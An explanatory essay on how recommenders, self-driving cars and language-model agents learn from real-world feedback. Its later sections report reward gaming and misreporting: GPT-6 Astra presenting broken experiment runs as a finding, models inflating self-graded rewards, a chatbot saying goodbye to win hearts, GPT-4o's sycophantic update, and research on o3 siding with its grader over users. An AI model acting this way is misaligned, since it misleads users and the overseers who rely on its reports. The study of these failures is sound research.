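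A behaviour with a probability of 0.5% turns up in about one task in 200. If a system learns from customers and the other 199 attempts fail, 199 customers get a bad result for every good example. In a simulation, the same failures use only computing time.

### The cost of a trial

Chen and colleagues explored on YouTube by filling part of each page with videos drawn at random from those the model already rated as likely choices. They did not draw from the whole catalogue because some videos would be inappropriate. Watch time did not change significantly, so the exploration did viewers very little harm. The team then trained a model partly on exploratory data from 5% of users, and watch time rose by 0.07%. Even a gain this small can justify the trials, because a poor recommendation wastes only a few seconds of someone's attention.

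A self-driving car can't pick a slightly less likely steering angle just to see what happens, because a bad choice can kill a passenger or a pedestrian who never agreed to take part. Developers therefore have to do most of their exploring in simulation, on closed tracks or with a person ready to take over.

An agent's mistakes vary so much in severity that none is typical. A poor draft wastes a minute of reading, a wrong flight booking wastes money, and an agent with write access to a company's database can delete it. Suppose an agent tries an unusual approach in 1% of a million tasks, and one in 1,000 of these attempts goes badly wrong, for a total of ten failures. Ten bad email drafts would do little harm, but if the tasks involved live databases, ten companies could lose their records, and the operator would have had little warning from the average harm per attempt.

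Operators can let an agent experiment where a person can undo the result, such as on a separate copy of the code, and can require approval elsewhere. But each request for approval interrupts someone, and approval provides little protection if the user grants every request without reading it.

### AlphaZero's hours and driving's decades

The best-known argument about how the consequences of mistakes affect learning comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. In both cases, a better system could handle more demanding situations, which produced better data, which improved the system. This process took hours for AlphaZero and over two decades for self-driving cars. Second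 Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, reports that AlphaZero took three hours to surpass every human chess player. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slower progress in driving to safety, which limited how much developers could scale up each round of the loop compared with the one before.

Suppose a self-driving car developer starts with 10,000 road miles and will only double its mileage after each safety review. It would need more than 14 rounds to reach 200 million miles. If it could safely increase its mileage tenfold each time, it would need fewer than five. At one round a year, doubling would take about a decade longer, however quickly the developer's model learns from each mile.

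Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to face a milder version of the problem. Errors in booking travel or serving customers matter far less than crashes, but they think such errors are still serious enough to make learning from real use difficult. They add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and that privacy concerns may prevent it from sharing data, so the loop may have to run separately in different organisations. Second Thoughts notes the possible reply that skills such as coding may be easier to develop in the lab, and that a system that became extremely good at them might then need less feedback elsewhere.

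The comparison with AlphaZero does not isolate the effect of safety. AlphaZero's mistakes did no harm, but it also had the exact rules of the game and an unambiguous winner, and driving has neither. Recommenders are a third case, because their mistakes do little harm but they have no exact rules to simulate and no clear definition of winning. Their operators can complete the loop in hours, as AlphaZero's developers could, yet none of the YouTube changes described above improved watch time by as much as 1%, and one had no significant effect on it. YouTube was already a mature product, which partly explains the small gains. Even so, when mistakes do little harm, the loop seems to run faster without each round becoming very informative.

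Cursor's live training shows that agents can learn from paying customers, at least in programming. Programming is a favourable case because the programmer can inspect and reverse Composer's edits. The training doesn't show that an agent could learn the same way while making payments or changing medical records, where Narayanan and Kapoor's concern is stronger.

### What each system can rehearse

If real trials are expensive, a system can practise elsewhere. Computers are unusually well suited to this, because a virtual machine is a working computer and not just a model of one. A developer can save its state, let an agent try something, and restore it exactly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a model that writes Python code, runs it in an isolated environment where a crash harms nobody, and uses the output in its next step, for up to five rounds per problem.

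The method works less well when a task depends on something outside the machine. A developer has to imitate a bank's website or a supplier's ordering system, and may get details wrong. If an agent sends a real email, restoring a saved state won't unsend it.

Traffic is harder to simulate because other road users react. A recording shows what the driver behind did when a Waymo car braked at a certain moment. If the simulated car brakes a second earlier, the recording no longer shows how that driver would respond, so the developer needs a model of human driving to predict it. Recommenders have the same problem with videos they never showed, because the log contains only the outcomes of the old system's choices.

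People's reactions are the hardest thing to simulate for all three systems. In 2018 Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation of YouTube viewers unworkable. That judgement now looks too pessimistic, since RecoMind's policy was trained against simulated users and later did well with real ones. But Matveev and colleagues warn that a model of users learns from the old system's logs, so it may be least accurate about the choices a new system would make more often, and nothing in the logs limits the error.

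Their answer is to combine the model of users with importance weighting. For a single choice, the combined estimate is

(predicted reward of the new policy) + *w* × (actual reward − predicted reward of the logged choice)

Suppose the model predicts that the new policy will earn 0.6 on average. The log contains a choice for which the model predicted 0.5, but the listener's response was worth 0.8. With a weight of 2, this record adds 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 to the estimate, raising it to 1.2. Other records will lower it, and the average over many records is correct if either the predictions or the weights are accurate. The weights still multiply over a long session, so the method does not remove the difficulty with long tasks. Matveev and colleagues tested their recommender only on a public dataset of past listening, so its advantage in session reward is an estimate.

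Research on agents often avoids the problem by leaving the user out. Clay and colleagues restricted their experiments to tasks that a program can check, because in a real conversation what happens next depends on what the person does.

### Where agents are better placed

Language-model agents have the clearest advantage over recommender systems and self-driving cars when the whole task takes place inside a computer, a program can check much of the result, and a person can reject the work before it has any effect. Fixing a bug is a good example. The agent can practise on thousands of similar bugs, restoring the software to exactly the same state after each attempt, whereas a recommender can't undo a viewer's reaction and try again. A person can then review the fix before it is used, but a car in traffic can't wait for someone to approve a turn.

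With the customer's permission, the operator of a language-model agent could copy a real project, let the agent attempt the same request 16 times, and show the customer only the attempt that passed the most tests. This would partly overcome the normal limit of one attempt per real request, although the customer would still judge only the version they saw. A recommender can't test 16 different next videos on the same viewer in this way, because the viewer would remember the earlier ones.

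The advantage shrinks the more an agent's work involves other people. An agent that negotiates refunds deals with customers, whose reactions are as hard to simulate as those of YouTube's viewers. Its conversations are so long that old logs quickly become less useful, and it can't take back a promise as easily as it can undo a change to code. Operators will probably extend such an agent's permissions in stages, as developers did with driverless cars, and each stage will limit how much the agent can learn before the next.

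## How much feedback arrives, how soon and at what price

What a system learns from trying something depends on how often feedback arrives, how long it takes, what it costs and how much information it carries. A system can do well on some of these and badly on others, so saying that it has "lots of data" doesn't adequately describe its feedback.

| Feedback | How often | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
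| Viewer watches or skips a clip | every clip | seconds | almost none |
| Viewer still uses the app a month later | once per viewer per month | weeks | waiting |
| Human driver steers and brakes | many times a second | none | a driver and a car with sensors |
| Car crashes | very rarely | none | injury and damage |
| Program tests an agent's code | every attempt | seconds or minutes | computing time |
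| Expert reviews an agent's report | rarely | hours or days | the expert's time |

### Frequent signals and rare ones

Recommenders and self-driving cars each get plenty of one signal and very little of another. A video app logs a reaction to every clip, but it can measure only once a month whether a viewer has stayed for another month. If the viewer watches 100 clips a day, that single measurement reflects about 3,000 recommendations.

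In driving, a developer who records a person's steering and speed ten times a second gets 36,000 examples an hour of what to do in a given situation. Nobody has to label them, because the driver's movements are the labels. Crashes are far rarer. If people crash once every 500,000 miles and average 30 miles an hour, the developer collects about 600 million of these examples for every crash. Hard braking and near misses are more common than crashes, so they partly make up for the shortage of crash data.

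Agents usually lack an equivalent of the human driver. Office work leaves a finished spreadsheet or contract, but rarely a record of each step that produced it. The recordings of developers' sessions used to train Grok 4.5 come closest, but few other professions record their work in such detail.

### Waiting for the result

Late feedback makes recent results look worse than they are. Suppose that 10% of people who click on an advertisement eventually buy the product, with exponentially distributed delays averaging five days. After one day, only 18% of the eventual buyers have bought. If the company counted the clicks that hadn't yet led to a purchase as failures, it would measure a purchase rate of 1.8% instead of 10%. It could wait a month for nearly all the purchases, but its model would then always be a month out of date.

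A better method is to treat silence as partial evidence. If *p* is the share of people who eventually buy and *τ* is the average delay, the chance that someone who has not bought after *t* days will still do so is

*p*e^(−*t*/*τ*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^(−*t*/*τ*))

In the example, this chance is 8.3% after one day and 0.55% after 15 days, so the model can learn a little from a fresh click and more as time passes. An agent's operator could reason the same way about code that nobody has had to repair yet. But an advertiser can estimate the delays from millions of past purchases, while faults in an agent's work may surface after an hour or a year, depending on the job.

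Delay also limits how many rounds of deployment and learning an operator can complete. An operator that updates every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, can complete about 1,750 rounds a year, while one that waits 30 days for each result can complete 12. If the slower operator still releases a new version every five hours while it waits, each result will be for a version 144 releases old, and the data will be far from on-policy. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but an agent that runs a month-long project may have to wait until the end to find out whether it succeeded.

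### How much information a verdict carries

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

| Success rate | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits |
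| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 bits |

At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits of information because it is rare. But 99 attempts out of 100 fail, and each failure carries only about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. This average does not depend on the length of the task. At the same success rate, an agent that works through 100,000 tokens before it receives a verdict gets no more information from it than an agent that writes ten.

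In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared this limit with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next token of existing text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. Most text becomes predictable once the model has learned a lot about language, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, an attempt ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so a verdict supplied less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half, which lowers the figure to about a millionth of a bit per token.

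Ord also points out that a model that already succeeds nearly every time learns little from each further success. This may partly explain Karpathy's march of nines. As an agent goes from 90% reliability to 99% and then 99.9%, the information in an average verdict falls about sixfold and then about sevenfold. The operator therefore needs proportionally more tasks to collect the same number of bits, and spends more even if each task costs the same. The same applies to a fleet of cars that rarely makes a mistake.

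Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives some experimental support for the idea that verdicts carry little information. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The lab trained a Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the verdicts could supply at most 320,000 bits. Even the smallest possible LoRA, with 3 million added weights, was as accurate as training the whole model. When the lab instead trained models to imitate large sets of written answers, small LoRAs ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. These results fit the theory, but they show only that a small change to the weights was enough, not how many bits the model absorbed.

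The lab also calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 5.3 million attempts, which gave it at most 5.3 million bits of feedback. A popular product can collect more than that in a day. If Cursor's Tab showed a suggestion in response to a quarter of its 400 million daily requests, and programmers accepted 30% of them, their reactions would carry up to 88 million bits. A recommender-like product can therefore learn a lot from many reactions that each carry little information, but an agent that does a few thousand long jobs a day doesn't get enough reactions to do the same.

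### Do a few bits matter?

Reinforcement learning has improved language models a great deal, even though each verdict supplies at most one bit of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that responds to Ord, notes that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten updates, which pretraining practically never does. Its speculative explanation is that a verdict's bit is about whether a task succeeds, while most of the many bits from pretraining help to predict the wording of text and only a few concern success.

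A comparison in the essay supports this view. Developers can train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which gives it a target at every token, but according to the essay this works less well than reinforcement learning on the verdicts. If only the number of bits mattered, imitation should work far better.

Ord anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that the number of bits only limits how much a model can learn, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He guesses that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it practises but does little to broaden its abilities. The essay also describes the gains as narrow, and says the method works only when pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour.

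The essay *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's site, explains why a weak starting point slows learning so much. An untrained model that has to guess one right word out of 100,000 receives about 16.6 bits when the trainer shows it the word. When the trainer says only "wrong", it receives almost nothing, and it will need something like 100,000 guesses to find the word. The essay assumes that each tenfold improvement in success rate takes about the same amount of computing. On that assumption, going from 0.001% to 10% takes four times as much computing as going from 10% to nearly 100%, and right-or-wrong verdicts carry little information for most of the way.

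The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Verdicts can quickly improve an agent at work it already does fairly often, but they are a poor way to teach it a profession from scratch. The reply to Ord also assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want. Engineers can come close to this for mathematics problems, but not for most customers' requests.

### Which step was at fault

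A verdict on a long task also doesn't show which actions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment. The simplest training methods make every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed attempt less likely. If an agent fails a 40-step task because it misread a file at step 3, these methods make the 39 good steps less likely too. They still work over many attempts, because good steps also appear in successes and the undeserved penalties and rewards tend to cancel out.

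Detecting whether a habit helps an agent can take a very large number of attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time if it runs the existing tests before editing, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. A researcher who knew only whether each attempt succeeded would need about 385 attempts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the habit raised success only from 50% to 51%, the researcher would need about 39,000 of each. Training has to pick out the same small effect from the same noise, although it doesn't run a formal test.

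In recommenders, feedback is usually easy to trace to its cause because a viewer reacts to one clip at a time. Tracing it is much harder when the system learns from retention, since any of 3,000 clips might have driven the viewer away. In driving, the cause of a crash often lies in the few seconds before it, so an engineer has only a short period to examine. An agent's decisive mistake can occur anywhere in the task.

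One remedy is a value function, a model that predicts the chance of success at each point in the task. If the prediction drops from 70% to 30% after the agent reads a file, that step scores −0.4, and steps that leave the prediction unchanged score 0. Another remedy is a process reward, in which a judge scores the individual steps. In comments included in *sft v rl* (2025), the researcher Susan Zhang argues that the limit of about one bit per attempt comes from using a single verdict, not from reinforcement learning itself. When individual steps are scored, the information from each attempt can grow with the length of the task.

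Accurate scores are hard to get. *bits per sample* cites DeepSeek's report on its R1 model for the problems developers have had with process rewards, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* adds that value functions have done worse than simpler methods on language models. Wrong scores for each step add numbers to the training data without adding information about success.

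### The price of a judgement

A program can check a mathematics answer or run software tests using only some computing time. For most other work, someone has to read the result. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, needed people to do this when it tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning experiments, with one try at each (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Every model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get.

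The researchers then judged the 66 results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) acknowledge in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks, and one of their examples shows why. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader has to examine the experiment's set-up to see that the finding is false.

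The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their results if a person had submitted it. A pass-or-fail grade would therefore have been "fail" every time, giving almost no information. The detailed grading showed that the models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Hand grading is thus most valuable where pass-or-fail grades are least informative, but the operator has to pay an expert to do it there. Epoch graded another round by hand in November, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees.

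Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in a three-day AI safety competition. He found the organisers' estimate of 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written comments, about right. At 25 minutes each, people would need 2.2 million hours to judge as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from, or about 1,100 years of full-time work.

Human judgements are also noisy. Schipper found that his own standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level on the scoring scale, although he had tried to hold it steady. According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, people in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, agreed only 70% of the time on which of two pieces of work was better. If each comparison has a right answer and graders make mistakes independently, 70% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A single judgement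 then carries at most 0.31 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable verdict, so an operator would need at least three judgements to match one reliable verdict.

A language model can grade work much more cheaply than a person can, but an agent trained on those grades could learn to produce whatever scores well, including work the model mistakenly grades highly.

### Errors, corrections and explanations

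All these calculations cover feedback that is only a verdict. Agents often receive much more information than that, and much more than a recommender gets when a viewer skips a clip. A failed program may return a message that identifies the faulty line. A customer may explain what was wrong, or an employee may correct a draft before sending it. Identifying one faulty step among 40 equally likely ones provides 5.3 bits, more than five times the maximum from a verdict. Being shown the correct sequence of ten actions, each from 50 equally likely options, provides 56 bits.

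The bank-customer experiment by Tablan and colleagues was designed to measure the difference between learning from verdicts alone and learning from corrections. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to find the bank's rules among roughly 700 policy documents. An attempt succeeded only if the bank's database ended in exactly the right state. With verdicts alone, the agent could record what to avoid after a failure, but not guess at the right answer. With corrections, it also saw how its actions differed from the verified ones.

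| Mistral Large, 97 tasks | No memory | Verdicts | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success over four attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved on the first attempt | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Tasks solved on the fourth attempt | not given | 14 | 23 |
| Solved, of 84 the agent without memory never solved | 0 | 5 | 22 |

At a success rate of 6.4%, a verdict carries about a third of a bit of information, and the agent could learn only from what it happened to discover, which is why it learned to do so few new tasks from verdicts. Corrections beat verdicts by 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 11.1), so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. But each version ran only once, and another run might give a somewhat different gap.

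On the fourth attempt, the agent still failed 74 of the 97 tasks, although it had already received the correct actions for nearly all of them. To use a correction, it had to write a usable rule, find it again and recognise that it applied. After solving a task with the help of corrections, the agent solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it had learned from verdicts alone. That comparison is not quite fair, because the tasks it solved with verdicts alone were probably easier for it.

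*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used written feedback to change a model's weights. The models played two small puzzle games without knowing the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. After each move, the game returned a sentence of feedback, such as a message that the player had hit a wall, but no numerical reward.

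1. The model plays a number of games.
2. It reads the records and writes general lessons about the rules and good strategy.
3. As with Cursor's hints to Composer, training adjusts the model to give each token, without the lessons, the probability that a frozen copy gives it with them.
4. The improved model plays new games, and the process starts again.

The written feedback thus becomes a target for every token. On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion weights initially succeeded 7.3% of the time. Its success rate rose to 23.8% when it could read its own lessons, and to 31.1% without seeing them after it had trained on them. Progress levelled off within each round but resumed when the improved model collected new games.

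Training on more text did not always help more. On Sokoban, another model went from 7.5% to 21.4% after training on extracted lessons, but only to 7.8% after training on the raw records of play. The raw records contained everything in the lessons and much more, so the result depended on whether the model could pick out the useful part.

The two experiments gave opposite results on whether a model does better with another model's lessons than with its own. In the banking tasks, Mistral Large averaged a 28.9% success rate with rules written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, higher than even the 23.7% it reached on the fourth attempt with its own rules. In Frozen Lake, the small model reached only 22.7% with a larger model's lessons, compared with 31.1% with its own. A likely reason is that the banking notes mostly recorded facts about the bank's rules, which any competent model can apply, whereas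 the larger model's game strategies, as Dong and colleagues suggest, were too advanced for the smaller one. If so, an operator can obtain a factual correction once and reuse it in many agents, but may have to teach skills to each model separately.

Both experiments used accurate feedback in settings where the rules stayed the same. Results look less promising in harder settings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and concluded that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. Detailed feedback gives agents more to learn from than clicks give recommenders, but agents don't yet make full use of it.

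The best corrections for an operator are those that users make anyway in their own work. When a programmer repairs an agent's code or an accountant fixes its spreadsheet, the operator gets an expert's answer at no extra charge. These corrections may become rarer as agents improve, because users will find fewer mistakes and some will stop checking. The operator will then have the least feedback on the mistakes that remain.

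## Whether the feedback shows that the task succeeded

Feedback can be frequent, fast and easy to collect, yet give no information about whether the system succeeded at its task. How much information it gives depends on how closely the signal is related to the result.

In some cases the signal is part of the outcome. If a company wants people to watch its videos, a viewer who watches one to the end has done what the company wanted. In other cases the signal comes from someone who observes the outcome. A safety driver who takes over from a self-driving car has seen the road and decided that the car was about to make a mistake. The driver may be too cautious or too slow, but is judging a real event. A signal can also be only a guess. For example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking, the agent writes that it has done so, and the customer thanks it. The customer can't open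 the airline's database, so the thanks are a response to the agent's message, whether or not the booking was cancelled.

Whether a signal measures the outcome or only a proxy for it also depends on what the operator wants. A click is only a proxy if the company wants people to enjoy the video and not just click on it. People may click on a video because of a misleading title, then leave disappointed ten seconds later. Watch time is a better proxy, but people can also spend an hour watching something and regret it. Recommenders therefore don't have perfect feedback either, but they have the advantage that viewers have at least seen the video before reacting to it.

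### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds at a share *s* of its tasks, and customers approve of a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. The share of approved attempts that really succeeded is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

If customers approve of failures as often as successes, the share of approved attempts that succeeded equals *s*, the success rate across all attempts. An operator who trains on approved attempts then does no better than one who picks attempts at random.

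*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found that a satisfying conversation was weak evidence that the agent had succeeded. It used τ²-bench, a test in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change an order or a flight booking and a program checks whether the agent did it correctly. Three people read 150 of these conversations without knowing the results. They rated 40 as satisfying, and the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%), compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 73%, and the raters were not the customers themselves. But a language model that rated many more conversations from the customer's point of view did little better. Of those it found satisfying, 32.7% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. When a language model could also see the customer's goal and the agent's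 tool calls, only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed.

Automatic checks can make the opposite mistake. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 users who asked agents for the same tasks in their own words. One user wanted to confirm a price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped and waited, and the user gave it five out of five, but the checker recorded a failure because the agent hadn't sent the offer. Stops that the user had asked for accounted for 11.2% of the cases in which agents lost points. When an agent met every requirement on the checker's list, the simulated users gave it the top rating only 62.7% of the time. A check against a fixed instruction is still a proxy if the user wanted something slightly different.

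### A year of learning from reactions

These studies measured feedback without training on it. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models (versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights) on various kinds of feedback, in 127 simulated runs that lasted from days to a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and each night training made the model more likely to repeat them.

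Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The first experiment compared several judges, with a user who reacted plainly to the result. Scores are out of 100 on shopping tasks the model never trained on, and the model started at about 13.

| Who decided what to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | not given | 42 |
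| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | not given | 14 |

A model trained on its own judgments of its work learned almost as fast as one trained on the true outcome, but then lost its gains. Kongsilp ran five such models, which also used the user's reactions, for a full year. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A model trained on the true outcome ended the year at 61. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't prevent the decline.

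Kongsilp then gave the decision to a separate model with fixed weights, which the learner could not change. This model received the user's reaction but not the work itself. The simulated users now behaved more like people, and some were polite about failures. One shopper left with the words "thank you so much for trying to help me!" after the agent bought nothing, and the judging model gave this the top score. Three of the five runs learned from such goodbyes on the first night, between one and three each. They fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

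An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this check reduced the share of polite goodbyes and polite complaints that the judge counted as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. But clear verdicts were rare, so these models learned from only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Between 90% and 98% of the attempts they learned from were correct, and Kongsilp could not explain the decline. Training on the true outcome for only two attempts a day would show whether scarcity caused the decline, but he has not run that test.

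In the last experiment the models worked on τ²-bench, where the customer can't see the database. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. With customers' reactions as feedback, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on the true outcome also lowered it, to 13%, probably because most of the successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at everything else. On airline tasks, which therefore give the clearest comparison, success rose from 28% to 35% with the true outcome and fell from 25% to 2% with customers' reactions.

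Before any training, the judge detected approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, but after only 6% of successful airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. If an agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks, the formula above implies that about 68% of the approved retail attempts are real successes, but only 5% of the approved airline attempts. Some airline tasks succeed only if the agent refuses a request that breaks the airline's rules. A customer is unlikely to thank the agent warmly for refusing, but may well do so for a refund that it should not have paid.

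### How far the result carries

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among the attempts a model learned from had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. (A value of −1 would mean that a run with a higher share of failures always ended with a lower score.) Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Results after the first night are better evidence, because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs in which a separate model read the reactions, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never learned anything.

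All the models were small, all the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shopping users himself. The skill was also simple. The models mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until they ran out of steps, and the collapsed models had stopped buying. Models that learned from any judge other than the true outcome also got a second try after a failure, so the judges were not compared under quite identical conditions.

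A large company would be less exposed to the first-night collapses. Each simulated model learned from at most six attempts that night, so one polite goodbye could make up much of its training. In a batch of 100,000 customers' reactions, a few goodbyes would hardly matter. But a larger batch only helps with random errors. If customers approve of failed airline tasks more often than successful ones, a company that collects 100,000 reactions will only measure that preference more precisely. The τ²-bench result is therefore more worrying for agent companies than the collapses in the shop, although the collapses were more dramatic.

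### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 a problem of this kind affected ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of the user and more recent data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and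 that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users in an A/B test liked it, and OpenAI decided to release it. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the training had just rewarded, so it was poorly suited to finding the problem. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

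Other research finds that people reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual when they risked distorting users' beliefs or taking over their personal decisions. This preference has limits, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an assistant. Average satisfaction was 3.76 with a strictly objective version and 4.41 with the ordinary one, but the ordinary version also scored higher than both versions designed to flatter.

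### Why training widens the gap

A proxy that is accurate at first can become inaccurate once a model is trained on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied heart reactions, which users of Meta's chatbot gave to about one message in 1,000. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot. The team trained a model to predict hearts and checked it against ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly on hearts. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the number of hearts those versions received. The team then trained new versions to raise the predicted number.

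| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. Among the ten earlier versions, better chatbots had tended to earn more hearts, and the prediction was reliable for chatbots like these. But training reinforced whatever raised the prediction, which led to replies that the earlier versions had rarely produced.

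In a simple model of how the gap grows, the score is the sum of quality and charm, which vary independently and by the same amount. If training selects answers that score 2 points above average, they will on average have 1 extra point of quality and 1 of charm. At 6 points above average, they will have 3 of each, so the score overstates the improvement in quality by 3 points instead of 1. Quality still rises in this example, but it stops rising when it is hard to improve further and charm is still easy to add. It falls if the two conflict, as when the chatbot ends a conversation that the user wanted to continue.

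In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to its own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as when the reward was based on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which raised its estimate whether or not the answer was right. Averaging the estimates of four different models did not prevent the collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also reports early gains followed by a risk of collapse, in models rewarded for giving consistent answers. An operator who looked only at the first part of such a run would conclude that the proxy worked.

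### Learning what the grader wants

Meta's chatbot learned one particular trick, but a model could also learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is the process that scores a model's output in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy the grader and a model that tries to satisfy its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

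To test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the users', researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of it on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. If the first copy then writes many more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's stated preference over the users'.

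They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed much less from version to version, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to invented documents.

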